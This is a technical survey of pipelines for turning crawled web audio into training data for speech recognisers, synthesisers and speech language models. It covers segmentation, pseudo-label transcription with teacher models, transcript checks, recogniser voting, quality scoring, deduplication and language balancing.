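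Even a small error rate in language identification can ruin the data for a language with little audio in the crawl. Suppose a crawl has a million hours of English and 1,000 of Bulgarian, and the classifier labels 0.5% of the English as Bulgarian. That adds 5,000 hours of English to the Bulgarian set, five times the amount of real Bulgarian audio. Such errors may explain why Koluguri and colleagues could keep only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian audio in one of their collections.

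They ran Whisper twice, first to predict the language and then to transcribe with that language fixed, and removed samples that contained more than one language. Such samples were common in European Parliament recordings, where an interpreter's voice joins the speaker's. The rule also removes speech from people who naturally switch languages mid-sentence. For SwanVoice, Li and colleagues made up for the shortage of such speech by using another synthesiser to turn 100,000 written Chinese-English texts into audio.

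### Cutting into segments

The simplest method is to cut at pauses, but people also pause in the middle of sentences. *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a forced aligner, software that matches each word of a draft transcript to its time in the audio. The pipeline then cuts at sentence-ending punctuation and keeps segments of 1 to 20 seconds.

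The choice of segmentation method may matter little to the final model's accuracy. Koluguri and colleagues tried voice detection, forced alignment and timestamps from two speech recognisers, and found no significant difference. The methods did differ in how much computation they needed. Whisper's word-level timestamps were too imprecise, so the new segments had to go through Whisper again. Timestamps from NVIDIA's Parakeet made that second pass unnecessary for about 60,000 hours of English.

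Bad cuts leave part of a word at the start or end of a segment, and a synthesiser trained on these segments may swallow final syllables. Tian and colleagues adjust each boundary using word timing and the energy of the sound nearby. PilotTTS removes truncated clips with a detector.

Developers also have to decide how long a silence may last before it ends a segment. The limit is two seconds in SwanVoice and Kimi-Audio. The OpenMOSS team sets no limit for MOSS-TTS, because a pause between two stretches of speech by the same person is a natural part of the turn. But the team does cap length, and as the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* describes the rule, it keeps only the first hour of a longer recording.

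The *Emilia2* team avoids choosing a single length by cutting each recording in three ways:

| Type | Length | Main rule | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short utterances | 0.5 to 30 seconds | Same speaker, gaps under 3 seconds | 146,325 |
| Long single-speaker passages | 30 seconds or more | Pauses of up to 6 seconds stay in | 155,688 |
| Dialogues | 30 seconds or more | 2 to 6 speakers, at most 5% overlapping speech | 96,452 |

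The three add up to about 398,000 hours but come from 229,000 hours of distinct audio. The team stores each recording once and saves every segment as a pair of start and end times, so the overlap takes almost no extra disk space.

### Why the order matters

A detector may classify speech under a loud soundtrack as music and discard it. Separating speech from music before detection keeps that speech, and *Emilia*, *Emilia2* and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* all do this. But the separator must then process every hour of audio, and at the yield of *MOSS-Speech*, more than half of that computing would go to audio with no detected speech. Separation also adds artefacts to recordings without music. Jung and colleagues detect speech first and clean only the segments that need it, as does PilotTTS. This uses less computing and adds fewer artefacts, but loses some speech under music.

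Other constraints come from what each tool needs as input. Long recordings have to be split before clustering, preferably at a silence. Jung and colleagues use pieces of under five minutes because longer ones can exhaust the diarisation model's memory. Language identification has to come before transcription when the recogniser is chosen by language. Tadevosyan and colleagues run it immediately after format conversion, which avoids further processing of audio in the wrong language. However, they identify the language by a vote across segments, so a short foreign clip can remain in an otherwise Spanish programme.

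Losses also compound from one step to the next. If each of five steps keeps 95% of the good speech that reaches it, only 77% is left at the end.

### Three recipes

Speech recognisers need training audio that resembles what users will record, so developers leave the noise in. Koluguri and colleagues convert recordings to 16 kHz, find the speech and cut it into pieces of at most 40 seconds (Whisper used 30-second pieces), without separating voices from music. When Tadevosyan and colleagues removed noisy recordings from a Spanish recogniser's training data, error rates mostly stayed the same or rose.

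Synthesisers need one clean voice per segment. For MOSS-TTS, diarisation produces single-speaker segments, and a later check discards any segment whose transcript still has a second speaker's tag. PilotTTS's developers add detectors for overlapping speech and for synthetic speech, which is now common online, and kept about 200,000 hours. For JoyAI-Voice 2.0, JD.com's team separates music from every recording before diarisation. Synthesisers of long dialogues need segments with more than one speaker, because they have to learn pauses and changes of speaker from real conversations.

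**Speech language models** benefit from long context, so developers cut recordings as little as possible. In *MOSS-Speech*, full-length video recordings still have to be divided if they run past about 19 minutes, the most that the model's 14,336-token context can hold at 12.5 audio tokens a second. A word aligner places the cuts that divide the podcasts into short interleaved chunks.

Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, also need the overlapping speech that a pipeline for speech synthesis removes. Jung and colleagues extract the overlapping part, split it into two voices and match each voice to the right speaker. They tested this on artificial mixtures of two equally loud speakers. When the voices overlapped completely, a speech recogniser's word error rate was 48.9% on the mixture, 15.6% after separation and 5.3% on the original clean recordings.

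They then trained Moshi, an existing full-duplex model, further on 83 hours of audio prepared this way. In a test of whether it could let the user go on talking, its rate of wrongly taking over fell from 100% to 29%, but it did not get better at waiting through a user's pauses. Long context for this kind of model has to come from many turns rather than a long monologue, because training became unstable and the model stopped responding when one person spoke for more than a minute. They therefore used only stretches with at least three consecutive turns, none longer than ten seconds.

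### One podcast, three results

The table shows how many minutes of a two-hour podcast with two hosts and a guest remain after each step. The numbers are invented for illustration. Six minutes are music alone, four are long pauses, and eight have speech over music. In another eight minutes two people talk at once, and a two-minute clip is in French. A speech detector run on the unseparated audio misses half of the speech over music.

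| Step | Recogniser | Synthesiser | Speech language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and loudness | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Music separation | Skipped | 120 | Skipped |
| Voice detection | 106 | 110 | 110 |
| Diarisation | Skipped | 102 | 110 |
| Language identification | 104 | 100 | 108 |
| Cutting | 101 | 90 | 108 |

The recogniser's version leaves out four minutes of speech over music, along with the music, the pauses, the French clip and three minutes of tiny fragments. The synthesiser's version keeps those four minutes, because separation removes the music, but leaves out the overlapping speech and ten minutes of interjections under three seconds. The language model's version leaves out the same four minutes but keeps the pauses, the overlapping speech and the interjections in their original order.

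The three sets of segments differ more in number and length than in total duration. The synthesiser gets about 600 clips averaging nine seconds, the recogniser gets about 300 averaging 20 seconds, and the language model gets a few long stretches, broken only where the music or the French clip was. If the developer splits the podcast into six 20-minute pieces for clustering, the three speakers will end up with as many as 18 labels.

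The synthesiser's 75% is close to the 78% that He and colleagues measured at the same point, after diarising and cutting 667 hours of audio. Transcription reduced this to 66% of the original hours, and the final filters, mainly for audio quality, reduced it to 39%. A synthesis project would therefore probably keep less than an hour of this podcast.

### Running the pipeline on millions of hours

A pipeline that processes millions of hours of audio will run for weeks on many machines, and some of them will fail. JD.com's team arranged its pipeline as a directed acyclic graph, a network of stages in which work never returns to an earlier stage. According to *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, each stage is an independent program that tolerates faults. The team groups long recordings into packages and sends them out through a message queue, a list from which machines collect their next job. When a stage finishes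 a package, the system passes it to the next stages.

With this design, a crash should interrupt only one package at one stage while the rest of the pipeline keeps running. Developers can give slow stages more machines, and run decoding on CPUs while GPUs handle separation. Stages that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. While several recognisers transcribe a segment, other models compute its speaker embedding and the numerical representation of the sound that the synthesiser will train on. A final stage combines the results into training records.

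Keeping the results of every step also helps. PilotTTS's developers store rejected segments with their quality measurements, so a later project with looser requirements can use them without starting again.

Three teams have published the speed of their whole pipeline, including transcription:

| Pipeline | Hardware | Reported speed | Hours of audio per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090 | 667 hours in 4 hours | 21 |
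| Jung and colleagues | 8 A100 | 10,000 hours in 55 hours | 23 |
| *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* | 240 L20 | 200,000 hours a day | 35 |

At these speeds, 100 million hours would take between 2.9 and 4.8 million GPU-hours, or $9 million to $14 million at $3 each. That is at least 60 times the $150,000 estimated earlier for a single pass with a fast recogniser. Much of the difference comes from slower recognisers. When Jung and colleagues timed the processing of a two-minute sample, transcription with three such recognisers took 13.9 of the 21 seconds, voice detection and diarisation took 1.9, and optional noise removal took 5. The Kimi team's cluster could process its 13 million raw hours in 65 days, but at that rate 100 million would take about 500 days.

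## Transcribing the audio automatically and checking the transcripts

Cutting the audio leaves developers with millions of short recordings and no reliable text for them. If a careful transcript takes four hours of work per hour of speech, transcribing 10 million hours would take 20,000 people working full-time for a year. Developers instead use an existing speech recogniser, the teacher, to produce transcripts called pseudo-labels. Software discards the transcripts that look wrong, and a new model, the student, trains on the rest. Sometimes the student becomes the next teacher.

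### Teachers and students

A recogniser's headline score is a poor guide to how well it will transcribe a particular source. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* gives the recogniser's word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings as 1.19%. On Mandarin meetings, its character error rate is 5.47% when the microphone is close to the speaker and 21.52% when it is far away. If a developer used Hy ASR 3.0 to produce training transcripts of meetings recorded from across a room, about one character in five would be wrong.

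Tadevosyan and colleagues describe a teacher-student procedure for a small recogniser. They first train it on transcribed speech alone until it stops improving. Some earlier methods used the model's own transcripts for training before it had reached this point, which risks filling the training set with bad text. The model then transcribes all the untranscribed audio, and training continues on both sets, with parts of each input blanked out at random. After each pass through the data, there is a 20% chance that the improved model rewrites stored transcripts. In the last stage, they average the weights of the student's three best versions to make a separate teacher, which writes the new transcripts.

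The test of the procedure used LibriSpeech, keeping the transcripts for 100 hours of audio and hiding those for the other 860. The model itself generated all the pseudo-labels. The table gives word error rates for one of the model's two output layers.

| Training | Clean test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcribed hours only | 15.67% | 35.78% |
| Plus 860 hours, transcribed once | 9.16% | 24.23% |
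| Plus 860 hours, transcripts refreshed, 75 epochs | 6.12% | 12.15% |
| The same, 150 epochs | 5.56% | 10.49% |
| 75 epochs, then 75 with the averaged teacher | 5.30% | 10.07% |

The second row shows that a student can do better than its teacher. The teacher got about a sixth of the words wrong on clean speech and over a third on harder speech, and the student trained on its transcripts had error rates 42% and 32% lower. Many of a teacher's mistakes are inconsistent. It gets a word wrong in one recording but right in many others, and the student learns the more common pattern. Blanking out parts of the input also helps, because the student has to recover the same text from less information.

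Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of better labels fairly well, since the audio and the number of epochs are the same. Refreshing the transcripts cut errors by a third on clean speech and by half on harder speech. The gain would probably be smaller with a stronger teacher, because a recogniser that starts with a 5% error rate has fewer mistakes to correct.

Tencent's team uses the same idea when tuning Hy ASR 3.0. In each round, the best model from the previous round is the teacher that transcribes the tuning data, and the team also keeps improving the other parts of its labelling pipeline. For pretraining, on tens of millions of hours, the team instead combines transcripts from several recognisers. Redoing those transcripts repeatedly would take a lot of computing. Complete pipelines transcribe 20 to 35 hours of audio per GPU-hour, so one pass over 20 million hours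 takes between 570,000 and a million GPU-hours.

### How Granary checks a transcript

NVIDIA's Granary dataset is the best documented case of a single teacher with many checks. Koluguri and colleagues transcribed and checked the audio in these steps:

| Step | What it does | Main fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| First Whisper pass | Predicts the language | Transcripts in the wrong language |
| Second Whisper pass | Transcribes with that language fixed | Switching language partway through |
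| Speech detection | Passes on speech with a 400-millisecond margin | Text invented over silence, and clipped words |
| Language check | Removes samples with more than one language | Mixed audio, such as interpreted speeches |
| Repeated n-grams | Flags phrases that recur abnormally often | Recognisers stuck in a loop |
| Overlong words | Flags implausibly long strings of letters | Garbled output |
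| Known phantom phrases | Flags text from a list of stock inventions | Fluent text that nobody said |
| Character rate | Compares the length of the text with the length of the audio | Missing or surplus text |
| Character set | Looks for letters the language does not use | Wrong language or script |
| Punctuation | A language model restores it, with a 5% limit on deviation from the transcript | Unpunctuated text |

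Speech recognisers like Whisper write a transcript one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends partly on the text before it. Once such a model has repeated a phrase two or three times, another repeat becomes the most likely continuation, and the transcript may fill up with copies. Ordinary speech repeats words too, so the check has to look for an abnormal amount of repetition among n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Too strict a threshold would remove song lyrics, prayers and ordinary phrases such as "no, no, no".

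The character rate is the transcript's length in characters divided by the audio's duration in seconds. English spoken at 150 words a minute comes to about 15 characters a second, counting spaces. Tadevosyan and colleagues use the same kind of filter and reject anything below 5 or above 21. That range keeps most slow and fast speakers, but it also lets through a transcript missing half of what was said, since the rate would fall only from 15 to about 7.5.

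The character-set check takes little compute and catches some language errors that a speech classifier misses. For example, Russian uses the letter "ы" and Ukrainian does not, so a transcript labelled Ukrainian that contains it is suspect. The check is much weaker for languages with nearly identical alphabets, such as Danish and Norwegian.

Punctuation helps a recogniser produce readable text and helps a synthesiser learn where to pause. But a language model asked only to punctuate may also correct the grammar or finish a sentence the speaker abandoned. Either change would make the transcript less faithful to the audio, so Koluguri and colleagues limit how much the punctuated version may differ from the original transcript.

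The pipeline took in 1,059,596 hours of audio and kept 643,238, although the text of the paper also gives the final total as 638,144. These totals cover the whole pipeline, so it is unclear from them whether the phrase list, the language check or the character rate removed most of the 416,358 hours that were lost.

Discarding that much can be worthwhile. In a comparison with the labels of MOSEL, an earlier dataset, Koluguri and colleagues reached similar accuracy with about half the data. But filtering also removes correct transcripts of unusual speech because they look suspicious, and the speakers most affected are likely to be those whom Whisper already transcribes poorly.

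NVIDIA (2026) announced Granary v2 on October 28, together with Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a recogniser that follows written instructions. Granary v2 covers more languages than the first edition but has 28% fewer hours. According to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary for the PyTorchKR forum, it is a set of manifests, files that list recordings with their labels, and NVIDIA also released the processing pipeline as part of its NeMo Curator software.

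Granary v2 covers more languages, but has little audio for some of them. Korean has only about 8.9 hours, from FLEURS and Common Voice, two collections of people reading set sentences aloud. Those recordings came with their text, so at least part of Granary v2 did not need a teacher model to transcribe it. NVIDIA places Korean in the recogniser's top quality tier despite the few hours listed, so the model must have learned Korean mainly from audio outside the published lists.

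### Agreement between several recognisers

Checks like Granary's can reject implausible text, but they cannot detect that a recogniser has written "fifteen" for "fifty". Comparing the transcript with a second recogniser's might reveal the error. If two systems that make different mistakes produce the same sentence, it is probably right.

JD.com's team chooses among several transcripts of each segment by how well they agree. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* describes a pipeline that computes the word error rate between every pair of transcripts, treating one as the reference for the other, and keeps the transcript that agrees best with the rest. The team reports substantially fewer recognition errors than with any single system, but gives no figure for the improvement.

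Choosing a whole transcript means accepting any errors in it. Tencent's team instead combines transcripts word by word with ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), a method that Jonathan Fiscus of the US standards agency NIST published in 1997. ROVER lines up the transcripts so that matching words fall into the same slot. Where a transcript has no word for a slot, it casts a vote for leaving the slot empty. In the general version, the score of a candidate word w is

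score(w) = α × N(w) / n + (1 − α) × C(w)

where N(w) is the number of recognisers that wrote w in that slot, n is the number of recognisers, C(w) is their confidence in the word and α sets the balance between the two. When α is 1, ROVER simply counts votes.

Suppose someone says "we met her in Leeds on Friday", and three recognisers each make one mistake:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
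| Recogniser A | we | met | her | in | leads | on | – | Friday |
| Recogniser B | we | met | – | in | Leeds | on | – | Friday |
| Recogniser C | we | met | her | in | Leeds | on | a | Friday |
| Vote | we | met | her | in | Leeds | on | – | Friday |

Each transcript has a word error rate of 1/7, or 14%, while the combined one has no errors. Pairwise comparison would do worse here. Any two transcripts differ by two words, so comparing them gives little reason to prefer one, and whichever one the software keeps will contain a mistake.

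Voting can fail to produce a majority. If the three recognisers had written "leads", "Leeds" and "lids", the result would depend on their confidence scores or on an arbitrary rule. The winning words can also come from different transcripts and form a sentence that no recogniser wrote. After the vote, Tencent's team filters the combined transcripts in several stages, and its later selection and balancing halved the data needed for pretraining.

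The benefit of voting depends on how independent the recognisers' errors are. Suppose three recognisers each get 10% of words wrong, independently of one another. The vote can be wrong only where at least two of them are, which happens for 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of words. If instead half of each recogniser's errors fall on words that all three get wrong in the same way, the combined error rate is about 5.8%, and in most of those errors all three agree on the same wrong word.

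Recognisers are likely to share errors, because they are increasingly trained on one another's output. Whisper large-v3 was trained mostly on pseudo-labels. Any recogniser trained on Granary has learned from Whisper's transcripts, so a vote between that recogniser and Whisper can count Whisper's errors twice. Unusual names, technical terms and strong accents are also hard for almost every system, because they are rare in the training data. Agreement between systems is therefore most misleading as a measure of confidence in these cases.

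A different kind of model can provide a more independent check. *Preserving Pretrained Expert Routing for Paralinguistic-Aware ASR* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in transcribing non-verbal sounds, such as laughter, along with the words. A recogniser transcribes the words and tags the sounds. A second model, built to describe audio rather than transcribe it, then lists the non-verbal sounds in order. The team keeps a segment from the web only if this list is consistent with the recogniser's tags.

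### Text that nobody said and speech that nobody wrote down

Transcript hallucination is worst where there is little speech to transcribe. Silence, applause and music give a recogniser almost no evidence of words, so it outputs text that often accompanied such audio in training. "Thanks for watching" is among the best-known hallucinations because many web videos end with music captioned with thanks to the viewer.

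To guard against invented text, Granary passes only detected speech to Whisper, checks the output against a list of known phrases, and tests the character rate. The character rate test works best on long segments. "Thanks for watching" has 19 characters, so over ten seconds of music the rate is 1.9 characters a second, well below the usual minimum. Over two seconds it is 9.5, which looks normal. The phrase list catches such short segments, but it also removes some podcasts in which the host really does thank the audience. Each language needs its own list, and the phrases that recognisers often produce by mistake in a small language may be less well known.

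Missing text is harder to notice, because what remains is often correct. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) compares transcripts from USR, a recogniser trained partly on pseudo-labels, with those from a revised version. In one 47-word passage from a talk about yoga, USR wrote "this cycle of every yoga class", leaving out 20 words after "of". In another passage, it skipped more than 40 words, starting near the beginning. Both times it jumped from one word to a later occurrence of the same word ("of" in the first passage, "so" in the second), which suggests that it lost its place in the audio.

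The revised version kept the passages that the earlier one had dropped. It relies more on CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which produces text in step with the audio frames and so cannot easily skip ahead. Filters would probably have missed the first of these errors, because the 27 words that remained of the original 47 still come to more than 8 characters a second at normal speaking speed, and the shortened sentence is nearly grammatical. Comparing the transcript with a second recogniser's would reveal the error.

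Hesitations disappear more systematically. Recognisers usually learn one convention for writing numbers ("25" or "twenty-five") and one for keeping or dropping an "um", and Park notes that training fixes this choice. Captions and published transcripts tend to leave hesitations out, so a teacher trained on them does the same. Voting makes this worse, because two recognisers that drop an "um" will outvote one that keeps it.

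How much this matters depends on what the student model is for. Dictation users usually want a tidy transcript. But a synthesiser trained on recordings whose transcripts leave out the hesitations learns to add an "um" where the text has none, and its user has no way to request one. Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe can be told which transcription convention to follow, so it can produce a tidy transcript of a recording for one purpose and a literal one for another. NVIDIA's technical report on the model starts from the premise that a recording has no single correct transcript. Developers of synthesisers could instruct such a teacher to transcribe every hesitation, though they would still have to check that it did.

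A teacher model trained to mark non-verbal sounds can also tag laughter that did not happen. To limit this, the competition team made ordinary speech with untagged transcripts about 20% of its training data. The examples come from LibriSpeech and AISHELL, a collection of Mandarin read aloud, and they teach the model that most speech needs no tag.

When people talk over each other, a transcription model also has to decide whose words to write. *Pandemonium* (2026), which is about transcribing a chosen speaker in long recordings, trains on the 5,400 hours with the most overlap from YODAS2, a collection of YouTube audio. The teacher receives the audio together with its diarisation but can still write one person's words under another's name, so the team discards any segment whose transcript gives two speakers the same five or more consecutive words at the same time. The team also filters for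 repeated n-grams and uses Kimi K3, a language model, to check that the text is in the language the teacher was told to write.

### Dialects and small languages

The checks described so far work best where recognisers are already good. Tencent's team measured the error rates of seven recognition systems, including two versions of Hy ASR, on its own test recordings. They ranged from 3.18% to 5.56% for Mandarin and from 4.81% to 19.40% for Cantonese. The worst system on Cantonese was among the better ones on Mandarin. A plain vote gives every recogniser the same weight, so two weak Cantonese systems that make the same mistake outvote a strong one. A developer would do better to choose the recognisers separately for each language, or to use only the best one.

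Some languages have no strong speech recogniser. *End-to-end Jordanian dialect speech-to-text self-supervised learning framework* (2026) describes a project that drafted its transcripts with Google's speech recognition service because it could handle the dialect. The developers did not trust the drafts enough to train on them, so annotators corrected them in Doccano, an open-source labelling tool in which reviewers can approve each other's work. Correcting a draft is faster than typing everything, but the work still grows with every hour of audio, so this method suits collections of hundreds or thousands of hours.

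People correcting a machine's draft may leave a plausible mistake in place because the draft has already suggested it. Tian and colleagues measured how much reviewers changed in LongCapBench, a test set of detailed audio descriptions in which a model drafted the labels and people corrected them. The reviewers changed 58% of the entries describing each sound in clips of up to a minute, and 91% in recordings of nearly two hours. Transcripts would need fewer corrections than these descriptions, which have up to 62 kinds of entry, but the comparison suggests that machine labels for long recordings need particular care.

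### What the student learns from bad labels

Results from experiments on label noise differ, partly because the experiments change different things. Tadevosyan and colleagues tested a character-rate filter on the data for a Spanish recogniser, in eight comparisons at 2,000 and 8,000 pseudo-labelled hours. The filter raised the word error rate as often as it lowered it, and never changed it by more than 0.25 percentage points. However, the filter had little to remove, affecting only about 5% of the audio in their Portuguese data. The result shows that removing extreme transcripts helps little when they are rare. Mistakes in the remaining 95% may still do harm, as the LibriSpeech experiment suggests, since better transcripts there halved the error rate on harder speech.

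Even poor labels can help when there is nothing better. The Portuguese recogniser had only 80 transcribed hours to learn from, and got 44% of words wrong on TED talks. Another 160 hours of audiobooks had incomplete transcripts, so the team ignored these and had the recogniser transcribe the audio. Adding the audiobooks reduced the error rate on the talks to 39%. Adding 2,000 hours of pseudo-labelled audio brought it to 27.4%, but at 2,500 hours it rose to 28.3%, and error rates on the other three test sets also rose. The machine transcripts may have begun to outweigh the small amount of human transcription, although a difference this small could also come from the particular recordings added.

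For Spanish, the team had 1,400 transcribed hours. Increasing the pseudo-labelled audio from 2,000 to 10,000 hours lowered the error rate on telephone calls from 30.4% to 29.5%, but raised it on the read sentences of Common Voice from 8.3% to 8.8%, slightly worse than with no pseudo-labels. The team suggests that the transcribed data was already sufficient or that the web audio did not resemble the test sets. Mistakes in the labels are another possible cause, and the experiment cannot separate the three.

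It is reasonable to expect more data to offset transcription errors that vary from one recording to the next, since they partly cancel out, but not errors that the transcribing model always makes. If Whisper drops every "um" in 1,000 hours of audio, it will drop every "um" in a million, and training on the larger set only reinforces the omission. Researchers often assume that more data makes up for errors in the transcripts. *Which Data Matter?* (2026), which selects training data from the English part of Granary, says that the dataset's scale and variability help to offset errors in the pseudo-labels, but does not test this.

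Tian and colleagues found such a habit when they trained LongCap, their audio description system, on 15,000 hours of audio labelled by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The teacher model described the first sounds in each clip fully and later ones in less and less detail, and LongCap learned to do the same. A filter that checked each description separately would have accepted nearly all of them, because a short description is not wrong.

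To fix this, the team used the student to find the sounds in another 10,000 hours of audio, then cut out each one and had the same teacher, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, describe it separately. After the student trained further on these labels, its descriptions stayed much more even from the start of a clip to the end. The teacher could already describe the later sounds, but did so only when it received them one at a time.

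## Scoring, filtering and balancing, and what they gained

A correctly transcribed recording may still not be worth training on, because the voice is muffled, the corpus already contains the same podcast under another title, or the speaker is reading out a long list of new subscribers. Developers therefore score the transcribed segments, discard some and decide how often the model trains on the rest.

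### Scoring the sound

The simplest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else in the recording:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB speech and noise are equally strong, and at 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power. A crawled recording contains only the mixture, so software has to estimate the noise, for example from the pauses between words. SNR also doesn't measure some kinds of damage, such as echo or heavy compression, which can make a voice unpleasant to listen to even when the pauses are almost silent.

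Listeners notice such faults, and researchers average their ratings into a mean opinion score from 1 to 5, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". Nobody can rate millions of hours by ear, so developers use neural networks that predict the average rating from the recording alone. A widely used one is Microsoft's DNSMOS (Deep Noise Suppression Mean Opinion Score). Its current version scores the voice, the background and the overall quality separately. A clear voice recorded beside a busy road should get a high voice score and a low background score.

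According to *DNSMOS P.835* (2021), the developers of DNSMOS ran 600 noisy clips through about 40 noise-suppression programs, had people rate the results, and trained a network to predict those ratings. It was not designed for choosing training data, and YouTube has a wider range of audio than the noise-suppressed speech DNSMOS was trained to rate.

Projects filter speech at very different quality thresholds. *Identity-Faithful Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with REAL-2MIX and VOXBLINK2-AVSE* (2026) keeps clips of web video with an overall DNSMOS of at least 3.3, which its developers treat as a practical setting rather than a definition of clean speech. For PilotTTS, Li and colleagues mark segments as deficient if they score 3.5 or lower or have a low SNR. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Raon-OpenTTS*, pooled 615,000 hours of open English speech for a synthesiser and found that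 the worst 15% of segments scored below 2.24. The two large audiobook collections in their pool averaged 3.20 and 3.22. These are some of the cleanest speech available, yet a cutoff of 3.3 would probably remove more than half of them, unless the projects used different versions of DNSMOS.

Thresholds do not transfer between predictors either. *Evaluation of preprocessing pipelines in the creation of in-the-wild TTS datasets* (2025) compares DNSMOS with another predictor, NISQA, on the same recordings. The DNSMOS scores had a lower median and a narrower spread, so a small change in the DNSMOS threshold can admit or exclude more audio than the same change in the NISQA threshold. Readers therefore learn little about the remaining audio from a paper that reports only "we removed low-quality audio".

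### Scoring the words and the manner of speaking

Acoustic scores don't measure what people are talking about. A physics lecture and a list of lottery numbers can have the same DNSMOS but very different value for a speech language model. *MiMo-Audio*, from Xiaomi, describes a text model that scores each transcript for conversational quality, density of knowledge and logical reasoning. An interview with a historian might score well on all three, while a lively chat between friends might score well only on the first.

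A transcript leaves out the tone of voice, so the team also trained a captioning model that describes the audio in ordinary sentences. The captions cover the character of the voice, its emotional style and the background. Developers can use them to find whispered speech or an angry phone call. The speech model also trains on captioned audio, among other kinds of data.

Xiaomi first uses a score threshold to remove noisy, poor or unsafe segments, then samples training data from the rest based on both sets of scores. A segment with a middling score can still appear, but less often. The team doesn't publish its thresholds, its sampling weights or the number of hours it removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scoring contributed to the result.

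A model that scores content from transcripts is likely to favour speech that resembles good writing over everyday talk, which is full of restarts and half-finished sentences. A separate score for conversational quality should offset some of this bias. Transcription errors also affect the result, so a good lecture may score low if it is in a language that the speech recogniser transcribes poorly.

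### Why Fish Audio reuses its filters as rewards

Fish Audio makes a speech synthesiser pretrained on more than 10 million hours of raw audio in about 80 languages. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that filter and label this audio. The first rates each segment for noise, speaker consistency, recording quality and intelligibility. Fish Audio trained it on thousands of hours of audio that people had rated, and it removes segments with overlapping voices or music that source separation missed. The second transcribes the speech and inserts descriptions of the delivery, such as a long laugh or an intake of breath, where they occur.

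After pretraining, Fish Audio uses the same two models for reinforcement learning. The synthesiser produces several spoken versions of a text, reward models score them, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. The quality model penalises noise and artefacts. The transcription model transcribes the synthetic speech, and the reward falls if the synthesiser drops words, adds words or leaves out a laugh it was instructed to produce. A third reward, from an external voiceprint model, measures whether the voice resembles the sample.

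Reusing them means that filtering and reinforcement learning apply the same standard for good speech. Developers usually train reward models separately from the data pipeline, so the two may apply different standards. For example, if the filter accepted relaxed, breathy delivery but a separate reward model had learned from studio recordings, reinforcement learning would push the synthesiser away from speech it had learned to produce from millions of hours of audio.

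Because the two stages share a quality model, they miss the same faults. If the model cannot detect a faint metallic sound, it lets recordings with that sound into the corpus and later gives full marks to synthetic speech with the same fault. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the synthesiser may find sounds that score well but that listeners dislike. Fish Audio combines three different rewards partly to guard against this. In its report, the total reward rises and then levels off, which confirms that the synthesiser learned to score well on the reward models, but not that separate reward models would have done worse.

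### Removing copies and unsafe material

Popular recordings appear online many times, as reposts, in compilations and on several podcast platforms. Training on each copy takes more computing time and gives its speakers extra weight. Copies of test recordings are worse, because a model trained on them gets a misleadingly low error rate on the test.

Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, looked for copies among 17 million English transcripts with MinHash, a method that avoids comparing every pair. Software breaks each transcript into overlapping runs of five tokens, applies 112 different hash functions to the runs, and keeps the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two transcripts share the smallest value equals their similarity s, the share of all their distinct runs that both contain. The software sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight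 and marks two transcripts as duplicates if they agree on a whole group:

P(marked as duplicates) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability is about 5% for transcripts that are 50% similar, 77% for those that are 75% similar and over 99.9% for those that are 90% similar. The filter removed 505,000 transcripts, or 3%.

That may undercount the copies, because the method compares text rather than sound. Suppose two uploads of the same interview have transcripts from different sources that differ in one word in ten. Only about 59% of the five-word runs in each transcript also appear in the other, so the two are 42% similar, and the formula gives about a 1% chance of detecting the duplicate.

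Searching for duplicates by comparing audio can produce many false matches. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) checked whether any of the 227 clips in a new test set of Greek business meetings had leaked into their training data. Two checks based on acoustic similarity produced large numbers of false matches, thousands in one case, because any two meetings sound alike. They then compared the waveforms directly, allowing for a shift of up to half a second, and found no duplicates. Direct comparison is strict, but it would probably miss a sped-up copy.

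To keep test material out of the training set, Ngo and colleagues searched the transcripts for any 10-gram that also occurs in TED-LIUM, a test set of TED talks. They found matches in only 286 transcripts. Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* describes removing test utterances from the training data, along with near-copies of their audio or text.

Developers disclose much less about unsafe content. Xiaomi says it removes such content but does not define it. A classifier that reads transcripts can find threats or explicit descriptions, but it may also remove news reports and interviews with victims, and it cannot detect a recording that is harmful because of its sound.

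### Balancing languages and domains

Even after filtering, most of a crawl is in a few languages and comes from a few kinds of programme. Developers correct for this by oversampling scarce material. A common rule draws each language with probability proportional to n^α, where n is its hours of audio and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the model trains on languages in proportion to their hours, and with α = 0 it trains on all of them equally.

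In the crawl with a million hours of English and 1,000 of Bulgarian, setting α = 0.5 raises Bulgarian from 0.1% of the training examples to about 3%. Over a million trained hours, the model would train on each Bulgarian recording about 31 times and on most of the English once. Any wrong transcripts in the Bulgarian set would be repeated as often.

Petrocheilos and colleagues found that a larger version of their recogniser had begun to output stock phrases whatever the audio contained. The fault got worse when they added a pool of Greek speech with machine transcripts and sampled it more often. They traced it to the way they had standardised the transcripts, combined with how often they repeated the pool.

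One build of their small project's training set was balanced by language, with 540,245 examples each of Greek and English. Another 46,794 examples mixed the two languages, and 42,281 contained only silence or noise and had empty transcripts, to teach the recogniser to write nothing when nobody speaks.

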